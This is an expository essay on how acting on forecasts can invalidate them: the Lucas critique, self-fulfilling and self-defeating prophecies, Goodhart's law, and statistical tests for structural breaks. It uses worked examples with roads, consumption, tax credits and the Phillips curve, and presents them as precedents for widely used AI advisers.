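# The Lucas critique, structural breaks and models invalidated by their own use: precedents for AI advisers

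## How acting on a forecast can make it wrong

People use models of an economy, a market or a road network to decide what to do, and their decisions can change what the model describes. A model that fitted past data well may then stop fitting. Economists know this problem best through the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that estimated relationships shift when policy changes. Banks and investment funds met related problems when many of them relied on similar risk models or trading strategies, and since 2020 computer scientists have studied the problem in machine learning under the name of performative prediction. It now applies to AI advisers, meaning AI systems whose forecasts or recommendations people or institutions act on, such as a route planner or a chatbot that someone asks about a pension.

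### Models, forecasts and the weather

A model here is a rule that uses known facts to estimate something unknown. It may be a single equation or a large computer program. Its parameters are the numbers in the rule that the modeller must set, usually by estimating them from past data. A forecast is the model's estimate of an outcome nobody has observed yet.

Such a rule needs no theory of causes. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, recount how in 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau, now Wrocław, to tabulate how many people of each age were alive in the town. The table listed about 1,000 people in their first year of life, 855 in their second, and so on. Halley could use it to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so price a life annuity, without knowing why anybody died. Economists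 would call this a reduced-form relationship, which is a statistical regularity estimated from past data without modelling the decisions that produce it.

In economics, government policy often helps produce the regularity. A policy regime is the rule by which a policymaker, or an adviser with wide reach, responds to events. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever inflation passes 3%, each rise is part of the same regime. Raising the threshold to 5% would start a new one.

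Halley also forecast the return of a comet. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) used that comet to distinguish human affairs from natural ones. Predictions of its return do not influence its orbit, he pointed out, but a rumour that a bank is insolvent can ruin the bank. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had drawn a similar distinction in 1928. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, he argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome, and concluded that statistics and economic theory alone could never make such forecasting work.

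Acting on a forecast can make it wrong only if the quantity it predicts depends on what people do after hearing it. A rain forecast doesn't affect how much rain falls, but it does affect how many people get wet, since many of them will take umbrellas. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, argued that "forecasting risk does change the nature of risk", but that banks' risk models treat the market like the weather, as a natural process that the risk manager watches from outside.

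### Two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers go to work each morning by one of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes and Road B takes 15, plus one minute for every 50 cars on the road. On an ordinary morning, 600 drivers take A and 400 take B, so A takes 22 minutes and B takes 23. An app correctly reports that A is faster, and some of the drivers on B switch to A.

| Drivers who switch to A | Time on A (minutes) | Time on B (minutes) | Average over all drivers (minutes) |
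|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 23 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 24 | 21 | 23.1 |

The announcement that A is faster stays true until 25 drivers have switched to A, when the two roads take the same time. If 100 switch, A is three minutes slower than B, and the drivers who took the advice spend 24 minutes on a journey that used to take them 23. The two formulas are as accurate as before, but the claim that A is faster also depended on the split of 600 and 400, which the announcement changed.

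How soon this happens depends on the adoption share, the fraction of decisions in a system that follow a given model or adviser. If the app's users are spread evenly over the two roads and all follow its advice, a share of 6.25% is enough to move 25 drivers, and a share of 25% moves 100.

On real road networks, the effect of many drivers following the same navigation service varies by city and by service. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and raised the share of cars following them from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14% in Florence and by 4 to 7% in Milan. As adoption increased, carbon dioxide emissions, which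 rise with congestion, fell at first and then, for some services, rose again. In Rome, emissions with Google Maps were lowest at 40% adoption, and high adoption of Bing Maps raised emissions 9.1% above their level with no navigation. In Milan, though, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19 to 22% at full adoption. The simulated routes were based on typical traffic and could not steer drivers away from a jam as it formed, so a live service might do better.

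### Four ways for a forecast to fail

The crowding on road A is one of several reasons the forecast "A is faster" might turn out false, and these reasons look the same to the driver.

The app's model may have been wrong before anyone used it. If A slows by a minute for every 40 cars, the trip takes 25 minutes with 600 cars. Errors like this are common. Daníelsson tested standard risk models on daily prices from the 1990s, using each to forecast a loss that the market should exceed on only one day in a hundred. With one widely used type of model, losses exceeded the forecast between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as expected, depending on the asset and how much past data the forecast used. He added that a skilled risk manager could build a more accurate model for a particular case.

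The world may instead have changed for reasons unrelated to anyone's use of the app, such as a burst water main closing a lane of road A.

A model's forecast can fail because people respond to a policy based on the model, and Lucas's argument concerns failures of this kind. Suppose a city notices that 600 cars use road A every day, sets a toll of one euro and budgets for 600 euros a day. Some drivers switch to road B, which takes a minute longer but is free, so the toll raises less than the city expected. These drivers don't need to have seen the city's model, because they are reacting to the toll. The figure of 600 described their behaviour when there was no toll.

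Finally, a model that works for its first users can fail when so many people use it that their joint action changes the outcome, as when 100 drivers switch. This can happen without government intervention, and each driver may be acting sensibly on the information available. Daníelsson noted that assuming the market is too large and varied for anyone to move is fairly harmless as long as risk modelling is not in widespread use.

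In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which stay with the forecaster and have no effect on events, from public ones, which can affect them. They also showed that a public prediction can sometimes still come true. Their distinction helps to tell these cases apart. With a wrong formula or a burst water main, the forecast would have failed even if it had been kept private. The toll revenue falls short only because the city acted on its figure, and the jam on road A forms only because drivers acted on theirs. In practice the cases are hard to separate, because nobody observes what would have happened had the forecast stayed private, and more than one cause can be at work on the same day.

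The remedies differ too. Better estimation would correct the wrong formula, and fresh data would show the closed lane. To budget for the toll, the city has to know how drivers weigh time against money. A driver deciding whether to trust the app needs to know how many other people are about to follow the same advice, which the travel-time formulas don't include.

### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

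Acting on a forecast can also push the outcome towards it. Merton imagined a solvent, well-run bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others, and the bank fails within two days. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads to behaviour that makes it true. The opposite is a forecast that changes behaviour in a way that makes the forecast wrong, such as the app's announcement about road A. Merton called this a suicidal prophecy, and others call it self-defeating.

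Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, made explicit Merton's implicit condition that at least some of those involved mistake the order of cause and effect. British drivers keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The depositors in a bank run think they have discovered that the bank was already bad. To show that they are mistaken, one has to establish that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, which is hard to do outside an experiment.

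The practical difficulty here is that using the model makes it look more accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If the visitor does watch, the platform's records will show a good prediction, whether or not the visitor would have watched without the prominent display.

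In medicine the same pattern could lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients, then decides to restrict it to those with the longest expected survival. A model predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, so patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. In an example with invented numbers, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours live six months when everyone is treated. Without treatment, the 40% drops to 25%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the groups.

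A hospital that checked only this ranking would judge the model a success and miss the gap between the predicted 40% and the actual 25%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if the predicted rates match the outcomes both before and after the hospital adopts the model, the model has changed nothing for the patients. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one, but in numerical experiments they also found harmful cases with ordinary treatment effects.

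Falling accuracy can also be a good sign. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) discuss job centres that predict which newly registered people risk long-term unemployment and offer them training. If the training works, some of them find jobs sooner and the predictions look less accurate. A model's accuracy after it goes into use therefore cannot show, by itself, whether using it did any good.

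### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law covers only some of the ways that acting on a forecast can make it wrong, though people often use it to refer to all of them. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England, originally wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own account, he describes how central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy in the early 1970s. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

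As Goodhart says, the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed all the measures, so the contrast between targeted and untargeted ones suggests that targeting played a part. Luck could explain some of that contrast, because a measure chosen because it fit past data best has usually been somewhat lucky and would tend to perform worse afterwards even if nobody targeted it. Goodhart calls his law a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, unlike the Lucas critique, which has an underlying theory.

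Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, dates from the same decade and concerns social statistics. Campbell wrote that the more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more pressure people face to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. In one American school experiment, contractors paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Police forces under pressure to solve more crimes treated burglars more leniently if they confessed to extra burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed.

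Neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's covers a model that was never right or a shock from outside. Goodhart's law requires somebody who is trying to control something, so it is close to the example of the toll on road A. Goodhart thinks it contains the core of Lucas's point but is somewhat wider, because authorities that have set a target may also change their own conduct to claim success. Many people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version is closer to Campbell's law and gives the impression that the problem is always cheating.

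Gaming a measure is only one way in which use changes data. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyze a pure case of gaming, in which people inflate the inputs to a scoring model at a known cost. Suppose a score rises by 2 points for each unit of some input, and faking *a* units costs an applicant the equivalent of 2*a*² points. Each applicant does best by faking half a unit, which makes every score one point too high. The statistician can foresee this and subtract the point, which makes the scores accurate again and leaves the applicants with the cost of faking but no benefit. The faking doesn't change the outcome that the score predicts, whereas in the example of the two roads the travel time itself changes even though every record is honest.

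Neither law depends on how many people follow the same forecast, though that number determined the outcome on the roads. AI advisers can reach large numbers of people at once, and governments and firms can also base policy on their advice. When such an adviser guides a large share of the decisions in the system it models, which of the failures that economists and financial firms have already met should people expect again, and which depended on conditions that no longer hold?

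## The Lucas critique: why estimated relationships shift when policy changes

The Lucas critique grew out of a dispute about inflation. By the late 1960s, economists were using large statistical models held by the US government and the Federal Reserve to estimate how far unemployment would fall if the country accepted more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that these estimates had no value, however well the models fitted past data, because the behaviour behind the data depended on the policies of the time.

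### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A.W. Phillips plotted UK wage growth against unemployment for 1861 to 1913. *The Phillips Curve and U.S. Macroeconomic Policy* (King, 2008) recounts that he averaged the figures into six points and fitted a curve through them. Wages rose quickly when unemployment was low and stagnated or fell when it was high. British data for 1948 to 1957, which Phillips had not used to fit the curve, lay broadly in line with it. But between 1861 and 1913 Britain was on the gold standard, which limited how far prices could rise or fall, so the data behind the curve included no period when a government kept inflation high for long.

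Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, drew a similar curve for the United States, using price inflation instead of wage growth. They guessed that stable prices would require about 5.5% unemployment, and that 3% unemployment would mean inflation of about 4.5% a year. They called the curve a "menu of choice", but warned that it described only the next few years and that policy itself might shift it, for instance by changing wage expectations. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, objects to the common claim that they presented the curve as stable and exploitable.

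By 1969, the main American models included a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. King reproduces the curves implied by three of them, including the Federal Reserve's. On average, a permanent cut in unemployment from 6% to 3.5% meant a permanent rise in inflation from 1% to 4.5%.

Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 argued that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment was only temporary. When the central bank stimulates demand, firms offer higher money wages to attract workers. Workers who haven't noticed that prices are also rising mistake the offer for a real increase, and more of them take jobs. Once they expect the inflation, they want money wages that keep up with it, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, the level it settles at when people forecast inflation correctly.

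Unemployment stays below the natural rate only while inflation exceeds what people expect. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of unemployment below it raises inflation one point above expectations, and people expect last year's inflation to continue. A government that starts from stable prices and holds unemployment at 3% will get inflation of 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 6% in the third. Friedman used the same 3% target in his own example, quoted in Cochrane's *Friedman 1968 at 50* (2018), and concluded that only accelerating inflation could sustain it.

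Inflation and unemployment then rose together. According to Bryan, in *The Great Inflation*, US inflation was about 1% in 1964, with unemployment at 5%. Ten years later inflation was over 12% and unemployment above 7%, and by the summer of 1980 inflation was nearly 14.5% and unemployment over 7.5%. Friedman and Phelps had predicted that the curve would shift as expectations changed, but other things changed too. Bryan also describes a quadrupling of oil prices after October 1973, the end of the dollar's link to gold, and official estimates that overstated how much the economy could produce.

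### A model whose parameters depend on policy

Lucas turned this dispute into a general argument about models. He began with the framework that he thought nearly everyone used for advising on policy:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, such as output, employment and prices. The variables in xₜ come from outside the model and include the ones that policymakers set, such as tax rates. The shocks εₜ are random. F is a known formula, and θ is the list of its parameters, which stay fixed. To compare two policies, economists put two future paths of x into the formula and see which gives the better path of y.

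The comparison makes sense only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses. Lucas saw no reason to expect that. The numbers in θ summarise decisions, such as how much households save out of an extra euro or how much equipment firms buy when it gets cheaper. These decisions depend on what people think will happen later. If the government starts to set taxes differently, people have reason to revise their expectations of future taxes, and so to respond differently to present ones. Keeping θ fixed means assuming that people's expectations stay the same even when future policy changes.

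In his replacement, policy follows a rule:

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

The numbers in λ describe the policy regime, and ηₜ is the random part of policy. In the earlier example, λ includes the 3% inflation threshold at which the central bank raises interest rates. Changing that threshold changes the path of interest rates, but it also changes θ, because borrowers and wage-setters adapt to the new rule. The econometrician therefore has to estimate the function θ(λ) instead of a single value of θ.

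To work out θ(λ) in particular cases, Lucas had to specify how people forecast. He used rational expectations, an assumption the economist John Muth had developed around 1960, under which people's forecasts match the true probabilities implied by the system they live in. These forecasts can be wrong on any occasion, but not in the same direction year after year. The critique itself requires only that people's expectations respond to policy to some degree, because θ can then move when policy does.

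Lucas ended the paper by condensing the argument into a syllogism, which runs roughly as follows:

- The structure of an econometric model consists of people's optimal decision rules.
- Optimal decision rules vary systematically with changes in the behaviour of the quantities that matter to the decision maker.
- Therefore any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models.

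The claim that a model consists of decision rules fits equations for saving, investment and wages better than it fits a production function. Lucas acknowledged that some parameters drift because technology changes. The claim that decision rules vary with circumstances holds for people who notice that policy has changed and stand to gain by adjusting. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud doubted that this was common, because he thought people paid attention to a policy change only when it affected them directly.

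The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. "Any change in policy" goes too far, because changing a tax that hardly anyone pays would leave most decision rules as they were. The syllogism also does not give the size of the shift. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues show in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* that the economists whose models Lucas attacked emphasized this gap. Franco Modigliani, for example, accepted in principle that people react to policy changes but objected to how Lucas's followers applied the idea. Lucas and his ally Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question, and economists later tested it.

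Lucas wrote that nearly everything in his essay was already implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and, earlier still, Frank Knight, and that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, two founders of econometrics, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Marschak's discussion appeared in a 1953 volume from the Cowles Commission, an American research group that set out to bring mathematics into economics. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) traces to that group the idea of a structural parameter, a quantity, such as a preference or a technical constraint, that is supposed to stay fixed when the policy regime changes. Lucas added worked examples in which a standard equation fits the data well but still gives the wrong answer about policy.

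### A permanent rise in income

Lucas's example about household spending starts from Friedman's theory that people spend a constant share, k, of their permanent income, which is the steady yearly income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven income they expect. To estimate their permanent income, people have to forecast what they will earn in the future.

Suppose a household's income changes partly for lasting reasons, such as a promotion, and partly through luck that is gone the next year. Muth showed that the best forecast of future income is then a weighted average of this year's income and past incomes, in which the weight shrinks by a constant factor, m, for each year further back. If d is the factor by which the household discounts income a year away, its spending follows this equation, apart from random variation:

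cₜ = k(1 − d)yₜ + kd(1 − m)(yₜ + m yₜ₋₁ + m² yₜ₋₂ + …)

In this equation y is income alone. An econometrician might find the equation by trial and error, without any theory, and would forecast the household's spending well with it for years.

The government then announces that it will pay the household an extra 1,000 euros every year from now on. Permanent income rises by 1,000 at once, so spending rises by 1,000k at once. The standard method is to add 1,000 to each year's income and apply the fitted equation. But the equation's weights come from a period in which a sudden rise in income was often luck, so this method counts much of the new payment as luck too. The predicted rise in spending in the nth year is only 1,000k(1 − dmⁿ). With k and d both at 0.9 and m at two-thirds, the results are as follows.

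| Year of the payment | Rise in spending predicted by the fitted equation (euros) | Actual rise (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 900 |
| 2 | 540 | 900 |
| 3 | 660 | 900 |
| 10 | 886 | 900 |

In this example the forecast gets closer to the truth each year, but Lucas showed that the error can persist if the payment grows at a constant rate. He also considered a payment that varies at random around zero. The equation then gets average spending right but its variability wrong, because a household that knows its income has become noisier will react less to any single year's figure.

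When people know a payment will not be repeated, the equation instead predicts too much spending. In the example above, it still predicts a rise of 360 euros in the year of the payment, but the household's permanent income has gone up by only 100 euros, so the household raises its spending by only 90 euros. Taylor (2013), in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, applied this reasoning to the one-off tax rebates that the US government sent out in 2008. In his regressions on data from January 2000 to October 2008, each extra dollar of ordinary disposable income was associated with about 21 cents of immediate extra spending. Each dollar of rebate was associated with about 5 cents, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A forecaster who had treated the rebates as ordinary income would have expected about four times as much immediate spending from them.

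### A temporary tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Governments can use it against recessions by offering it in bad years and withdrawing it in good ones, so that firms bring their purchases forward. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how such tax changes affected investment, and Lucas considered their work conditional forecasting at its best. But their method implicitly assumed that firms expected every change to be permanent, whereas a temporary credit is meant to make firms buy before it ends.

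The size of the error depends on what a machine will be worth next year. At the rates Lucas used, a machine loses 15% of its value to wear each year, and the firm could earn 14% on its money elsewhere. If the machine costs 100 euros new, and there is no credit and nobody expects one, using it for a year costs the firm 114 − 85 = 29 euros. A permanent credit of 10% cuts the purchase price to 90 euros, but it also lowers the price of the used machine, because buyers could get a new one with the credit. The yearly cost becomes 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1 euros, a fall of only 2.9 euros.

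If the credit will be gone next year, the firm pays 90 euros for something worth 85 a year later, so the yearly cost is 17.6 euros. In a year without the credit, a firm that expects it to return has good reason to wait, because anything it buys at full price will lose value when the credit comes back.

| What firms expect of the credit | Yearly cost without the credit (euros) | Yearly cost with it (euros) | Fall in cost when the credit comes in (euros) |
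|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever offered, but permanent once introduced | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| On every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, the capital that firms want changes in proportion to this cost. If the credit is off for five years and on for one, introducing it therefore raises investment by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implies. The multiple rises to about 7 if the credit comes and goes constantly. The firms and their machines are the same in every row of the table, and the responses differ only because firms expect the credit to follow a different rule.

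Lucas treated these as rough magnitudes. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that more realistic delays would make the ratio of 4.5 somewhat smaller. The ratios also describe the effect of a credit that takes effect under a rule firms already know, not the effect of adopting the rule. An accurate estimate for the actual US credit of 1962 would have required knowing what rule firms thought the government was following. Since the policy was new, he considered this difficult and perhaps impossible to find out.

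### Deriving a Phillips curve that shifts

To model the Phillips curve, Lucas imagined many producers who sell the same good in separate markets. Each wants to produce more when the local price is high compared with prices elsewhere, and the normal amount when all prices have risen together. But each producer sees only the local price, and so has to guess how much of any increase is shared by all markets.

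Let p be the general price level and p̄ the level that people expected on the basis of past information, both in logarithms, so that small differences are roughly percentages. The general level varies around p̄ with variance σ², and local prices vary around the general level with variance τ². If both follow a normal distribution, the producer's best estimate of the general level is a mixture of the local price and the earlier expectation:

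estimate = (1 − θ) × local price + θ × p̄, where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

(Lucas reused the letter θ, which here means a single number.) The producer raises output above normal by β times the gap between the local price and this estimate. Substituting the estimate turns that gap into θ × (local price − p̄). In the average over all markets the local differences cancel out, leaving

output = normal output + θβ(p − p̄)

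This is a Phillips curve with output in place of unemployment. Its slope is θβ. β depends on how easily goods can be stored and how willing people are to work more now and less later, and Lucas expected it to be fairly stable. θ depends partly on σ², which is larger when the government manages demand more erratically. If τ² is 1 and σ² rises from 1 to 9, θ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because producers learn that a high price in their own market usually means that prices are high everywhere. With β equal to 1, a price level two points above expectations then raises output by 0.2% instead of 1%.

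The curve can also shift without any change in slope. If people expect inflation at a rate π, the equation becomes

output = normal output + θβ × (inflation − π)

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, with some variation. An econometrician will find that output is 1% above normal when inflation is 4%, and may extrapolate that 6% inflation will raise output to 2% above normal. A government that raises inflation to 6% may get that extra output at first. But once people expect 6% inflation, output returns to normal, and raising it 2% above normal again would require 10% inflation.

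This reasoning also explained why early tests had gone against Friedman and Phelps. Around 1970 Robert Solow and Robert Gordon separately estimated how much of expected inflation workers recover in higher wages. Full recovery would rule out a permanent trade-off, but their estimates were well below that. They measured expectations using averages of past inflation with weights that added up to one, which assumes that people expect any lasting rise in inflation to continue in full. As King explains, Sargent and Lucas replied that American inflation before the mid-1960s had usually faded quickly, so sensible people would have expected much less. If only a third of a rise in inflation normally persists, such a test will produce an estimate of one-third even when workers recover all the inflation they expect. King cites later calculations in which the persistence of US inflation rose from about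 one-third in 1966–67 to two-thirds in 1968–70 and close to one after 1973. Economists' estimates of wage recovery also moved towards one over that decade. Economists had thought these estimates measured a feature of wage bargaining, but the results also depended on monetary policy.

In *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, a post on the blog Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner complains that Lucas's model rules out nearly everything that might go wrong in an economy. The model has only one good, and producers can be mistaken only about the general price level. That is a fair objection to using the model as evidence that inflation never has a lasting effect on output. But the model still supports the Lucas critique, because one coherent example is enough to show that a well-fitting slope can depend on policy.

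### Good forecasts and bad policy advice

Lucas praised the forecasting record of the models he criticised, and he thought it would improve further. He thought the models forecast well because forecasters did not really treat θ as fixed. They made little use of the data from 1929 to 1946, although in theory more data should always help. They re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation had been predicting too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant term by the average error. Adjustments like these made the forecasts issued with the Wharton model, a leading American model, better than those from its published equations.

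Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a formal version of this practice, in which the parameters take a small random step each period:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ζₜ₊₁

Here ζ is a random change with a mean of zero. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating θ stays close to its current value, so forecasts for the next quarter can be good. Forecasts for the distant future can be poor because there is no limit to how far θ can drift. Its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of time, so a parameter that moves by about 0.1 in a typical quarter will typically have moved by about 1 after 100 quarters. A model can therefore have small errors every quarter and still be useless for judging a policy's long-run effects.

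In the Phillips curve example, an economist who re-estimates the line every year will keep up with its shifts as expected inflation rises from 2% to 6%, and each year's forecast of output may be close. Yet each newly fitted line will seem to show that four more points of inflation would raise output by 2%, when such a gain is never permanent.

Lucas also rejected using the model only for the next few quarters in the hope that θ changes slowly. Some parameters change immediately. When the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households keep up their spending out of a smaller disposable income, so the fitted relation between the two is wrong from the first quarter. Where θ does change slowly, the eventual damage still counts against the policy. He noted that Phillips curves estimated in the 1960s gave a roughly accurate forecast of the first phase of the inflation but missed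 the shift that the inflation caused.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, simulated what happens when policymakers act on a model they keep re-estimating. In their artificial economy, the government uses an investment tax credit to stabilize output and investment. Economists estimate how firms invest, and the government calculates the best policy assuming that firms will keep investing the same way. Firms then adapt to the new policy, the economists conclude that the structure of the economy has changed, and the cycle starts again.

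In most of the simulations the process settled down, but Kydland and Prescott could always find a simple rule that performed better than the policy it settled on, usually by a substantial margin. In one case the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but performance got worse after the third, and the final result was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another the process never settled, and the economy's swings grew with every round. Kydland and Prescott described their models as far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations, so these runs cannot show how often real governments have been caught in such a cycle. But they show that re-estimating a model after each policy change does not guarantee a good policy, even when every estimate is correct for the policy in force.

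### Announced rules

Lucas thought that economists could still evaluate policy by comparing how the economy would behave under different tax rules, for example, provided that people understood the rules. The question of what will happen if the government cuts taxes this year has no definite answer, because the effect depends on what people think the cut implies about later years.

How a government changes policy therefore affects whether economists can predict the response. If it moves to a new policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people will recognise the pattern only gradually, and may at first see only more noise. Nobody can then predict how θ will move. If the government discusses the new rule openly and people understand it, economists have some hope of forecasting the response from past evidence on how θ varies with λ. In the tax credit example, an economist who knows the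 rule and knows that firms know it can calculate the effect. Lucas argued that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both have the same understanding of what is going on. He did not assume that people instantly see through whatever the government does.

Lucas also did not claim that rules always produce better results than the judgement of a capable official. He wrote that such an official might do better, but that no one could establish this from data in advance. Taylor regards the paper as constructive for these reasons, though he thinks many readers concluded from it that evaluating monetary policy was a "mission impossible" and turned to other research.

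Kydland and Prescott argued that rules can be better than discretion even when officials are well informed and want what the public wants. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would pay for dams once the houses were there. People know this, so they build. A law against building there would stop them, but announcing that there will be no dams wouldn't, because everyone can see that the government will change its mind.

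They applied the same reasoning to inflation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the natural rate of unemployment is 5%, that each point of unexpected inflation reduces unemployment by one point, and that the harm to society is the square of the inflation rate plus four times the unemployment rate. If people expect stable prices and get them, the harm is 20. The central bank can then reduce it to 16 by surprising everyone with 2% inflation, which brings unemployment down to 3%. But people can do this calculation too, so they come to expect 2%. Inflation is then 2%, unemployment is back at 5% and the harm is 24. The bank has made the best available choice at each step, yet everyone is worse off than under a rule requiring it to keep prices stable.

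An announced rule therefore helps only if people believe the government will still follow it when breaking it becomes tempting. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough for the public to notice a breach, and suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and tax rules that would take effect only after a two-year delay. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence". He thought this suited a preference for democratic decision making better than it suited the econometrics of his day.

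## Structural breaks: detecting them and identifying their cause

If Lucas was right, a model's parameters should change when the policy regime changes. A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of a relationship at some date. A new tax rule can cause one, but so can a war or an invention. Statisticians have good tests for finding breaks and estimating their dates. But these tests do not identify the cause, so they cannot show whether a model's own use undermined it.

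### Breaks, outliers and drift

On road A in the earlier example, the trip takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. An analyst could estimate this from daily records with a regression, an equation whose parameters make the squared errors as small as possible:

minutesₜ = a + b × carsₜ + eₜ

Here a is 10, b is 1/50 and eₜ is the random part of the journey time on day t. If the city permanently closes a lane and every 40 cars now add a minute, b rises to 1/40, which is a structural break. A new traffic light that delays everybody by two minutes would raise a to 12 instead. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, also lists breaks in variance, which here would mean that journey times varied more around the same line.

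Other events can make the forecast wrong without a break. A crash that stretches the trip to 40 minutes one morning is an outlier. If b rises slightly each month as the road surface wears out, the parameter is drifting, as in Cooley and Prescott's model. If 700 cars use the road instead of 600, the trip takes 24 minutes instead of 22, but a and b are unchanged and the equation predicts the delay correctly.

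A simpler model that always predicted 22 minutes would suffer a break on the day the extra 100 cars arrived. Whether a break occurs depends as much on the model as on the process that generates the data (Clements and Hendry, 2010, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*).

A structural break and an outlier look alike on the day they happen, and only later observations show which one occurred. The morning after a road accident, a commute is as likely to be shorter than the old average as longer, whereas after a lane closure commutes stay long.

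### Testing for a break at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a date chosen in advance. The analyst fits one regression to all the data, then separate regressions to the data before and after the date, and compares the errors. Suppose these are the records from four mornings before the lane closed and four mornings after.

| Cars | Minutes before the closure | Minutes after the closure |
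|---|---|---|
| 400 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| 500 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| 600 | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| 700 | 24.5 | 28.0 |

The best line for the first four mornings is 10 minutes plus one for every 50 cars, and each morning lies half a minute from it, so the squared errors add up to 1. The best line for the last four has one minute for every 40 cars, and its squared errors also add up to 1. A single line through all eight mornings leaves squared errors of 17.75. Chow's statistic is

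F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (T − 2k)]

where S is the sum of squared errors from the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate lines, k is the number of parameters in each line and T is the number of observations. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The top of the fraction is the improvement per extra parameter, and the bottom is the typical squared error that remains. Here F = (15.75 / 2) / (2 / 4) = 15.75. With so few observations, F would exceed 6.94 only 5% of the time if there had been no break, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis that one line fits both periods.

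This calculation assumes that the random errors are equally large in both periods and that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who notices that journeys got longer in March and then tests for a break in March will too often find one that isn't there.

### Searching for an unknown date

Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that an analyst who doesn't know the date of a break could compute the statistic for every possible date and take the largest. Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, uses a regression in which only one coefficient can change to explain why this search raises the risk of a false alarm. When the date is known, the analyst divides the estimated change by its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, and concludes that there was a break if the ratio is above 1.96 or below -1.96. When the analyst searches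 over many dates, a ratio that large is more likely to occur by chance. Someone who runs 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one.

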